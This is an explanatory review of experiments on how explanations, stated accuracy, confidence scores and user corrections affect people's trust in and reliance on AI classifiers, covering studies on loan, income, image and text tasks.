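Whether the students made a mistake is also debatable. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass may label 38 of 40 photographs correctly and still fail on dogs indoors. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment with a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. People rightly trusted it less once an explanation revealed this. In the cat and dog experiment, the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones, so the students were wrong to expect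 more failures, but they had little way of knowing that.

### Credit for bad models and discredit for good ones

The misplaced boxes made people undertrust the 95% accurate classifier, but a plausible explanation can also make people overtrust a bad model. Sadeghi and colleagues tested this with a system that guessed at random and was wrong half the time. Their 162 participants each made eight classifications in tasks where they could not easily tell whether an answer was right. Some saw only the system's answers, and others also saw explanations built to justify those answers, right or wrong. Participants who saw the explanations changed their answers to match the system's significantly more often, felt more confident, and rated their trust higher.

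Sadeghi and colleagues think studies of explanations disagree because they differ in whether users can assess the answer and whether the explanation is genuine. People who can assess the answer go by the system's performance and have little need for the explanation, while others use whatever else is on the screen.

This explains the tweet results well but the age results less well. Sadeghi and colleagues treat guessing ages as a task where users can easily judge the answers, but people guessing alone were off by ten years on average, so they could hardly tell whether 34 or 41 was the better answer. If users who can't check an answer rely on explanations, the faulty heatmaps should have raised their trust. They probably didn't because a heatmap that marks the wall behind someone's head doesn't look like a reason, whereas the random system's explanations did, even though they were false.

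The cat and dog photographs fit the theory worst, because the boxes had a large effect even though any student could check the labels. One reason may be that the students had to rate the boxes on every photograph, so they couldn't ignore them. Another may be that the researchers asked about future photographs. People can check a label without knowing how the classifier chose it, but they need to know that to predict its next answer.

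People's ability to check an AI's answer also depends on their expertise. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify 12 birds with help from an AI that was right about six of them. Its explanations could be wrong even when its identification was right. With written explanations, non-experts identified 49% of the birds when the explanation was correct and 37% when it was incorrect. Experts did better than the AI's 50% in both cases. Each person saw the correct and incorrect explanations on different birds, so differences between the birds may have affected the comparison.

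People may not check an answer even when they have the means to. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how much each qualification had counted for or against the applicant. For the low scores, the charts contradicted the CVs. In one chart, English skills counted against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English.

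The researchers had hoped that such contradictions would expose the errors, but people with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them. The charts made little difference for accurate scores. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better. Hunsicker and colleagues found the effect on wrong scores in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but their explanations evidently did not help people catch large errors that they had the information to catch.

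### Explanations without useful content

Other recent experiments have tested explanations that contain little or no relevant information. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people judged how large a model's error was after seeing the proper explanatory text, a text taken from a different case, or no text. They were right 47.9% of the time with the proper text, 45.8% with the misplaced text and 45.0% with none, and these differences were not significant. The proper text made people significantly more confident than no text did. The misplaced text also seemed to raise confidence, though that result just missed significance, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text.

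In a chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people scored higher on puzzles with useful explanations than with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds.

People with experience of AI may be less easily misled by explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied people who disagreed with an AI and then read a written explanation of its suggestion. Those without experience of AI switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion 76.7% of the time, and from a right answer to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. For those with experience, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%. They were more selective, but they also rejected almost half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*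 (2026) found the same problem with fluent but wrong rationales from language models.

### Whether an accuracy figure protects users

Stating a model's accuracy should help against both dangers, because the figure doesn't depend on how an explanation looks. Users who read that a system is right half the time on yes-or-no questions have reason to ignore even its most convincing explanations. If a classifier works in an odd way but labelled 95% of held-out photographs correctly, users who see that figure know that its method has caused few errors so far, at least on photographs like those.

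The evidence that accuracy figures work this way is weak. Hiding the model's performance made no significant difference in the age experiment, and an accuracy figure of 50%, shown by itself, made people follow the hotel-review model more often.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested a model whose accuracy figure was true but misleading. The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using a single rule: Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates pass, this rule was 93.7% accurate. The 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar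 candidates. Everything participants saw was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

People who saw both the accuracy statistics and the extra charts agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and their rate of overreliance was 89.3% compared with 75.3%. They evidently found the charts persuasive despite the statistics. The statistics may even have made the model look fairer, since ratings of its fairness across race, on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.9 without them and 4.8 in both groups that saw them. Correll and colleagues did not test the charts without the statistics, so how much the statistics contributed to the result is unknown.

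People would have learned more if they had also seen the accuracy of predicting that every candidate passes, which is 94.8%, slightly higher than the model's. The two methods differ only in their predictions for Black men, so the model must have been wrong about more than half of those men.

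## Income and loan decisions with confidence scores, accuracy and explanations on one screen

A confidence score can differ from case to case, unlike the accuracy figure for the bar-exam model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether such scores help people decide when to follow a model, and whether feature explanations help too.

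Online workers guessed whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The researchers added these numbers to give amateurs some of the knowledge an expert would have. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. They guessed first and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

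The model's confidence scores ran from 50% to 100% and closely matched how often it was right. The researchers drew eight of the 40 cases from each ten-point band of scores, which gave them more low-confidence cases than a random sample would have. This lowered the model's accuracy from 84% on held-out data to 75% in the experiment. People working alone were right 65% of the time.

### Scores that changed when people switched

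The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. Half saw the model's confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right on similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction before choosing whether to use it or had to choose without seeing it, and whether the model used marital status, the most important attribute. Participants whose model ignored marital status knew that it did.

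Without confidence scores, people chose the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the scores made them choose it much more often when confidence was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. This difference was significant (p < 0.001) and was similar when people had to delegate without seeing the model's answer. In the speed-dating experiment with confidence scores, high scores had no clear effect on switching, but each person there saw only high scores or only low ones and so could not compare the two.

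Participants switched to the model that ignored marital status no less often than to the full model. That was reasonable, because leaving out marital status lowered accuracy on held-out data only from 84% to 83%.

### Better timing without better answers

Zhang and colleagues expected the confidence scores to improve final accuracy too, but accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw them and people who did not. People with the model's help also did no better than the model alone on low-confidence cases, where human judgement should have been most useful.

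This happened because people were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, though the gap was smaller when the model's confidence was low. Suppose the model is right 55% of the time at its lowest confidence level and a person is right 53% of the time. A person who sees the low score has good reason to doubt the prediction, but using their own answers instead would make them slightly less accurate overall. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so a high score could change few answers.

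Zhang and colleagues describe this as an alignment of error boundaries, meaning that people and the model tended to fail on the same cases. Their design made this likely because both had the same attributes, and the helpful numbers in the table came from the model's own training data. People saw marital status when the reduced model did not, but this gave them little real advantage, since removing it lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

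The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Following the model every time would have raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, so the scores could have added only part of those ten points. With groups of 36 people judging 40 cases each, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about five points or more.

### Why bars did not work like scores

In the second experiment, nine new participants saw the prediction and a bar chart in place of a confidence score. The researchers made the charts with the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among the attributes according to how far each one pushed it up or down. Orange bars showed attributes that pushed the prediction towards a high income, and blue bars showed those that pushed it towards a low one.

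In principle, readers can work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars in the chart. Suppose marital status has the longest bar in two cases, contributing 4 units towards a high income in each. In the first case, everything else subtracts 3.5 units, leaving a total of 0.5, so the prediction is close to a toss-up. In the second, everything else subtracts only 1 unit, leaving a total of 3, so the prediction is much more certain.

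Participants who saw the charts apparently didn't do this sum. They switched at about the same rate at every level of confidence, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66). People who saw confidence scores switched significantly more than either group. Final accuracy was slightly lower with the charts, but the difference was not significant.

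Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning looked at whether the main reasons made sense. Marriage is a sensible reason to predict a higher income, and it often topped the chart whether the model was confident or not, so the explanation's plausibility couldn't help people distinguish confident predictions from unconfident ones. People may also have found the chart too much to take in, or ignored it.

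Nine people are too few to show that such charts never help. But groups of the same size were large enough to detect the effect of confidence scores, so any effect of the charts on switching was probably smaller. Nobody taught participants to add up the bars, which may also have mattered. In the hotel-review experiments, people had a tutorial before they saw the coloured highlights that seemed to help them recognise doubtful predictions.

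### Explaining 75% with weather forecasts and trains

If people don't work out a model's confidence from a chart, they may not understand a percentage either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked whether people rely too little on accurate systems because they don't fully understand the stated accuracy.

The 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, each described by twelve attributes such as income, credit history and the amount requested. They answered, saw the system's recommendation, and answered again. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the accuracy figure with one of three analogies: the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine is at protecting against covid, about as accurate as a five-day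 weather forecast, or about as reliable as French trains are at running on time.

| Shown with the recommendation | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 54% |
| Stated accuracy of 75% | 92 | 55% |
| Stated accuracy and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Stating the system's accuracy did not significantly change how often people agreed with it, how often they switched to its answer, or how well they chose between its answer and their own. Trust ratings did not differ either. He and colleagues counted seven correct recommendations across the ten applications, so accepting every recommendation would have made 70% of decisions correct. When people initially disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer only about four times in ten.

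People who saw an analogy were significantly less accurate, although no measure of reliance was significantly lower. The researchers suggest that the familiar comparison reminded people that the system could fail, which made relying on it feel riskier than it was. One participant, who usually distrusted long-range weather forecasts, "thought the same of the system".

People who knew the subject of their analogy well found the analogy more useful and felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on the system any differently. A follow-up with 248 people confirmed this. Each person judged twelve applications, four with each of three analogies. On a six-point scale, they rated their familiarity with weather forecasts at 5.1 and with French train punctuality at 1.7, yet they relied on the system about as much with both.

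He et al. conclude that people understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, because the task was harder than it looked. In a pilot, 20 people without any advice were right on 43% of the applications, and on only 20% of those chosen as difficult. Random guessing would have been more accurate, so these applications must have misled people. But the researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so overconfidence remains a guess.

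Another possible explanation is that 75% is not far above the accuracy people tend to assume when they see no figure. In the lie-detection study, for example, they guessed that the system was right three times out of five. He and colleagues chose 75% because a figure such as 95% would have made following the system an easy choice, and they acknowledge that higher figures might have had an effect.

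### Everything on one screen

Real decision aids may show accuracy, confidence and an explanation together. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested such a screen with 288 people and loan applications from the same public data set. One group had no help. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its 83% accuracy on held-out data. The other four groups each saw all of this plus one style of explanation.

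- The example-based explanation showed the three most similar applications in the training data, with the model's prediction for each.
- The feature explanation was a chart of Shapley bars.
- The rule explanation gave conditions, such as a threshold on one attribute, that almost always led the model to the same prediction.
- The counterfactual explanation showed three altered versions of the application that the model would have decided the other way.

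Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it. They saw the model's advice from the start and gave only one answer to each. The researchers chose the second eight so that the model was right on five (62.5%), well below its stated accuracy, to see whether people would rely on it too much.

They also included right and wrong predictions with high and low confidence. The rates below are averages calculated from their results for each application, and they cover everyone who had the model's help.

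| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 88% (2 applications) | 79% (2 applications) |
| Low confidence | 57% (3 applications) | 72% (1 application) |

People followed 84% of high-confidence predictions and 61% of low-confidence ones. They rated high-confidence cases as easier, with an average difficulty of 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for low-confidence cases. But the confidence score was a poor guide, because the model was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. Overall, people followed 69% of the right predictions and 77% of the wrong ones. They were correct 52% of the time, about ten percentage points below the accuracy they would have had by accepting every prediction.

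The scores were also hard to interpret. Cau and Spano calculated them from a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. If a yes-or-no prediction had only a 9% chance of being right, users should choose the opposite answer. The researchers acknowledge that they used uncalibrated confidence, having tried several standard methods of calibrating the model's probabilities without clearly improving them.

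### Four styles of explanation

No explanation style had a significant effect on overall accuracy at Cau and Spano's strict threshold (p < 0.01), contrary to their prediction that feature explanations would produce the most accurate decisions. Counterfactual explanations came closest to significance (p = 0.015).

Cau and Spano interpret the results of an exploratory analysis that separated right predictions from wrong ones as a trade-off, in which counterfactual explanations improve decisions overall but may confuse people when the model is right. Their estimates allow a simpler and more favourable reading, that the explanations help when the model is wrong and make practically no difference when it is right. The positive effect of 0.87 on the log-odds scale appears to refer to cases where the model was wrong. It corresponds to odds of a correct answer about 2.4 times as high as in the baseline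 condition. For cases where the model was right, adding the negative interaction of −0.84 leaves an effect of 0.03.

On this reading, counterfactual explanations helped people reject wrong predictions without making them reject more correct ones, as an explanation should. This may be because an altered application shows what the model's decision depends on. If the model would have accepted an applicant with a slightly different loan term, a person may judge that applicant creditworthy. But the evidence is weak because it comes from three wrong predictions and an unplanned analysis. The researchers report no comparable effect for the other three explanation styles.

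People didn't find counterfactual explanations helpful in this way, and rated them significantly harder to understand than feature explanations, which had no detectable benefit. Users who chose the type that seemed clearer would probably have picked the less helpful one.

### What people ranked last

Cau and Spano also asked the 192 people who saw explanations to rank what mattered most to their decisions. The applicant's details came first, the explanation second, and the AI information (the prediction, confidence and accuracy together) last. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking ranked the three in the same order as everyone else, though the researchers had expected them to differ.

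When the model's confidence was high, people ranked the AI information second, ahead of the explanation, but the two rankings did not differ significantly when confidence was low. Within the AI information, people ranked the prediction above both confidence and accuracy in high-confidence cases.

These rankings fit poorly with what participants did. They followed predictions 23 percentage points more often when confidence was high, a large effect given that the confidence score was part of what they ranked least important. They may not have noticed how much the score influenced them. Some of the difference may also have arisen because applications with high-confidence predictions were easier for people to judge. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the two causes are hard to separate.

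The effect of the accuracy figure is unknown because everyone who had the model's help saw the same 83%. The figure evidently didn't stop people from following mistakes the model made with high confidence. It may have encouraged them to, because it overstated the model's accuracy on these eight applications.

### Who can read the numbers

An accuracy figure or confidence score can help only people who know how to use it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults a test of 22 questions, half on mathematics and logic and half on machine learning. The participants then tried to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed the bigger crowd. They answered some of these questions without help and saw a model's recommendation for others. Some recommendations came with short videos, either optional or required,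 about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question, and its output for the pictures shown.

People often followed the model's wrong recommendations on questions they would usually have answered correctly without help. Among the questions the model got wrong, people on their own answered about 58% of the animal questions and 71% of the crowd questions correctly. Seeing the model's answer lowered both figures by 36 points.

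The videos did not help. People who watched them followed the model's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. The model's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the kind of question, but among people who had watched the video stating it, accuracy did not correlate with how often they followed the model.

Some of the wrong recommendations on animal questions came with a clear warning sign. The model gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, so it had hardly any basis for choosing between them. People still followed most of these recommendations, rejecting 28% of them, compared with 15% of wrong recommendations without this sign.

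Mathematical skill affected how people responded to the warning. High scorers in mathematics and logic who watched the video showing the low probabilities rejected these recommendations more often than high scorers who did not, while low scorers who watched it rejected them less often. Seeing numbers seems to have made the model more convincing to low scorers, even when the numbers showed that its recommendation was little more than a guess. But the difference was significant only for high scorers with medium knowledge of machine learning. The pattern was similar but less consistent on the crowd questions, where the warning was usually a dark or blurry photograph.

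Among people with medium knowledge of machine learning, those good at mathematics resisted wrong recommendations significantly better when they had to watch the videos. Among people with equal mathematical skill, those with medium knowledge did no better than those with little. The 19 people who scored high on both mathematics and machine learning resisted best, but they too followed many wrong recommendations.

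Suresh and colleagues compared people who already differed in skill, so a related difference, such as in patience or education, could explain the results. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, which may have tempted them to accept the recommendation.

Their results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that numeracy made no difference. One reason may be that He and colleagues asked people to rate their own numeracy. Self-ratings of machine-learning knowledge were very inaccurate in the study by Suresh and colleagues, where more low scorers on a test called themselves experts than medium or high scorers did. The two studies also showed people different information, and recognising that two low, nearly equal probabilities amount to a guess takes more skill than reading "75% accurate".

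### Learning to correct a distorted score

Even a skilled reader will make mistakes if the confidence score is misleading, as it was in Cau and Spano's loan applications. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people who use a system for a while discover this and adjust.

Each of the 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Every animation had the same number of dots of each colour, so only the score could help participants judge. The four conditions differed in what the AI's scores meant, but the AI was right half the time in all of them.

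| Condition | When to believe the AI | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above about 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below about 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 trials to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as people who saw the standard scores. People shown scores that were too high believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

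Reversed scores were much harder. People began below chance because they believed the AI when it was confident, and even at the end they were right only 69% of the time. That average combines learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted everyone who was right on 60% or less of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

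To describe what people learned, Li and Steyvers assumed that they translate the AI's score c into a belief v that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. A reader who takes the score literally has b = 0 and w = 1. A larger b raises belief at every score, a larger w makes belief rise more steeply with the score, and a negative w makes belief fall as the score rises.

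In the overconfident condition, b started at about 0.6 and w at about 0.55, so a score of 50% produced a belief of 65%, and a score of 80% produced a belief of 80%. By the last trial, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so a score of 50% produced a belief of 13%, and a score of 80% produced a belief of 88%. People had learned to correct for the AI's general overconfidence (lower b) and to respond more strongly to differences between its scores (higher w).

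In the model, people adjust b and w after every trial in proportion to their surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) minus their belief. If someone at the start sees the overconfident AI give a score of 80% and get the answer wrong, the surprise is −0.8. Li and Steyvers estimated an average learning rate of 0.46 for baseline trust after an error, so b falls by 0.37. The next time this person sees a score of 50%, they will put the AI's chance of being right at 56% instead of 65%. In the reversed condition, learners and non-learners adjusted b at similar speeds, but after the AI's errors learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast as non-learners did. By the end, w averaged −2.15 among learners and 0.01 among non-learners, who had stopped believing the scores but never worked out that a higher score meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

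### Two calibration errors

Li and Steyvers also measured learning with a version of the expected calibration error that compares the AI's accuracy at each confidence score with how often people judged it right at that score. The usual version compares the AI's accuracy with the confidence scores themselves. The two versions can give different results. For example, suppose an overconfident AI makes 100 predictions.

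| AI's score | Predictions | AI right | User believes the AI, early | User believes the AI, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 60% | 50 | 20% | 60% | 25% |

The AI's calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. The user begins by accepting the scores as stated, so the user's error is also 0.25. By the end, the user's error has fallen to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, although the AI's scores are as distorted as before. In the experiment, users' error fell significantly in all four conditions.

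However, a low value on this measure does not guarantee good decisions. Here too, someone who believed predictions at random, at a rate matching the AI's accuracy, would have an error of zero but make only 68% correct judgements. Believing every high-scoring prediction and no low-scoring one would raise the error to 0.20 but give 80% correct judgements.

### How far the learning carries over

Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may not need to prioritize calibration if people can correct distorted scores themselves, but their experiment made learning to do so unusually easy. The AI's right and wrong answers had such different scores that an ideal observer could have told them apart with 97% accuracy. In the standard condition, the way the researchers generated the scores implies that the AI was right about 96% of the time when its score was 60%. Participants only had to find the point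 on the scale where the AI went from usually wrong to usually right. A real model's scores separate its right and wrong answers much less cleanly, so users learn less from each outcome.

Participants also could not solve the task themselves, and they saw no attributes, accuracy figure or explanation that might have distracted them from the score. They learned the correct answer within seconds, 50 times in nine minutes. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

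Cau and Spano's participants got immediate feedback on eight practice applications, which had the same mix of wrong high-confidence predictions and correct low-confidence ones as the later applications. They still followed high-confidence predictions more often afterwards, probably because eight cases were too few to learn from. Participants in the dot experiment also hadn't learned to distrust the AI's high-confidence predictions after ten trials with reversed scores.

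## Classifiers that users correct, and how correcting them changes perceived accuracy

In the experiments described so far, people adjusted to a model that stayed the same. An interactive classifier changes during use because users correct its outputs and the corrections become new training examples. For example, when someone moves a message out of the junk folder, the spam filter flags fewer similar messages afterwards. A stated accuracy can therefore go out of date while people are using the model, and their own impression of its accuracy comes partly from fixing its mistakes.

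### How corrections train a model

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a training loop in which users correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. They started from active learning, a method that saves labelling work by choosing the cases likely to teach the model most and asking a person to label only those. The model begins with a few labelled cases, and each round then has five steps:

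1. The program picks an unlabelled case, typically one on which the model is very uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label for it.
3. The program shows the user a feature explanation of the prediction.
4. The user corrects the label or the explanation, or leaves both alone.
5. The program adds the result to the training examples and retrains the model.

If a classifier's prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the label is right but the reason for it is wrong, the user corrects the reason instead. Suppose a spam filter flags a real scam mainly because it contains the word "Tuesday". The user marks "Tuesday" as irrelevant, and the program makes copies of the message with "Tuesday" replaced by other words, labels the copies as spam and trains on them. A filter that still depended on "Tuesday" would get some of the copies wrong, so retraining pushes it towards using other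 words.

Teso and Kersting tested this kind of correction on 70,000 pictures of fashion products. They put a small patch in a corner of each picture, whose shade indicated the product's category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. A developer who tested the first network on held-out pictures with the same patches as the training pictures would have missed the fault, and could have stated a high accuracy in good faith.

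### Watching a model learn

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students on an introductory deep learning course to watch a simulated model learn. It had to recognise small black-and-white images whose two top corners were white. In each of three sessions, the students saw five predictions, the first three wrong and the last two right, along with an expert's correct labels. The sessions differed only in the explanations, which marked the two pixels that had mattered most. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of students.

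| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations that reach the right rule | Explanations that stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model learned to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Has it learned the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to test it on ten random images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The students were right to give the explanations weight. Two correct predictions in a row are weak evidence, since coin flips would produce them one time in four, but two explanations that mark exactly the right pixels are less likely to be luck. Wrong explanations had a larger effect than right ones, which convinced only two more students that the model classified correctly. They also made students less interested in testing the model on random images, although such a test would have measured its accuracy directly.

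In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 people taught models to predict incomes from census data. Depending on their group, they saw no prediction, the model's prediction alone, or the prediction with a bar chart of the attributes behind it. Each person taught one model that had barely started learning and another that had already learned from 200 labelled cases. In the group that saw the charts, average trust was 2.4 out of 5 for the early model and 3.0 for the more advanced one. The other groups did not show this increase.

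However, the charts led people who had done badly on practice cases to give less accurate labels than they did with the prediction alone, because they agreed with more of the model's mistakes. People who had done well gave more accurate labels with the charts. In an interactive classifier, agreeing with a mistake adds the wrong label to the training data. This did not measurably harm the models here, but each had received only 20 labels from its teacher.

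### Explanations without a way to respond

If an explanation shows that a classifier relied on a bad reason, users may want to correct it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations frustrate people who can't give feedback. Online workers reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Half of the workers saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some workers gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and some chose the three words in each email that they thought the classifier should use.

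The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 180 people each time. The weaker classifier, trained on 16 emails, was 76.5% accurate on held-out emails, and the stronger one, trained on 200, was 94.4% accurate. Of the 20 emails in the experiment, the weaker classifier got 15 right and the stronger one got 18. People giving feedback read that the classifier would use it only after the twentieth email, so everyone judged the same predictions.

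With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while giving feedback of either kind had the opposite effect. The least satisfied people were therefore those who saw the classifier's poor reasons but could not give feedback. The meeting assistant's slider similarly reduced disappointment without improving the assistant.

Choosing words also lowered people's ratings of the weaker classifier's accuracy, compared with giving no feedback, even though it raised their trust. The wording of the questions may explain this. People rated accuracy by whether the model "is able to" tell the two sports apart, and trust by whether they "would trust" it with their boss's email. After teaching a classifier over 20 emails, someone could reasonably think that it was poor now but would soon improve.

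The stronger classifier caused little frustration in any group, and neither explanations nor feedback affected its perceived accuracy. People who had to choose words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers should offer explanations and detailed feedback together.

People overestimated how much the classifier would learn. When asked about an email that the weaker classifier had got wrong, 82% of those who had given feedback predicted that it would now get the same email right, which was reasonable because they had just corrected it. But 53% of those who had given no feedback predicted the same, although the classifier had received nothing to learn from. One participant explained that such programs "get better as they function and learn algorithms". A user who believes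 this may treat an old accuracy figure as a minimum.

Smith-Renner and colleagues later retrained the classifiers to measure how much the feedback helped. Corrected labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and the words users chose raised it to 86.2%. The stronger classifier gained about one percentage point. Users could not have reliably noticed even the largest gain in a batch of 20 emails, where it would mean about 17 correct predictions instead of 15.

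### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked whether correcting a model changes people's opinion of it. They showed 153 online workers a simulated face detector, which drew boxes around the faces in photographs. Each worker reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs and estimated the detector's accuracy after each round.

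About half the participants corrected the detector's mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They read that the detector would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The others only marked each result as right or wrong and read that their answers would go to the researchers. In both groups, the detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

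People who corrected the detector gave lower accuracy estimates (p < 0.01) and lower trust ratings (p < 0.01) than people who did not, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected correcting the detector to raise trust if it improved and lower trust if it did not, because people in human teams trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions and less if the leader ignores them. People who made corrections still noticed the changes, since people who saw accuracy rise reported an improvement whether or not they had corrected the detector.

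Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. Participants could accept a correct result in a moment, but to fix a wrong one they had to find the face and draw a box around it. Thinking back over a round, they would then recall its mistakes more easily than its successes. They may also have resented the extra work.

The two groups also differed because only the people making corrections believed that the detector was learning. Perhaps they judged it more harshly for making mistakes after they had taught it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two differences by adding two groups while keeping the detector at 80%. One group corrected boxes without being told that the detector learned, and the other only marked results but believed that it did.

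Among the 107 participants, belief in learning had no significant effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.68). Correcting boxes had a borderline effect on perceived accuracy (reported p = 0.050, although the published test statistic gives about 0.057) and no significant effect on trust. People who corrected boxes reported a more negative change in the detector over time, but that result barely reached significance.

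The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objectively right or wrong. The 2020 experiment supports that claim, but the 2026 experiment neither confirms nor contradicts it. By a calculation from the test statistics, making corrections explains about 4.5% of the variation between people's accuracy estimates in 2020 and about 3.5% in 2026. The effect was similar in size, and the second sample was smaller.

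The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four groups in 2026 are the constant-accuracy groups from 2020. These reused groups had the original pairings of task and belief, while the new groups had the reversed pairings, so it is impossible to tell whether corrections matter more to people who believe the detector is learning or whether the later recruits were just different. The test of belief was also weak, since people who were told that the detector was learning only mildly agreed that it used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7).

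### Editing words instead of boxes

Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the design with a text classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected wrong labels and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third did the same and also edited the list of words. Reasonable people can disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, whereas a box around a face has only one right place.

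The first text experiment used online workers and a fixed order of passages. The second used computing students and varied the order, in case the convincing passages had happened to come last in the first experiment. The classifier didn't learn from feedback, and its accuracy stayed at 80% in every round.

| | Faces | Passages, fixed order | Passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
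| Cases per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Effect of feedback type on perceived accuracy | Lower with corrections, borderline (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Perceived accuracy from first to last round | Fell | Rose | Rose |

People who edited the words did not rate the classifier as less accurate than other participants did, but these experiments could easily have missed such an effect. By a rough calculation, an effect as large as the one in the 2020 face experiment would have reached significance slightly more than half the time in the first text experiment and about 40% of the time in the second. Both experiments would have missed it about one time in four.

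The trends across rounds are clearer. Everyone's estimates of accuracy drifted even though the actual accuracy never changed, falling for faces and rising for text. The rise was much smaller when the order of passages varied, so the fixed order may have contributed to it, but the participants also differed.

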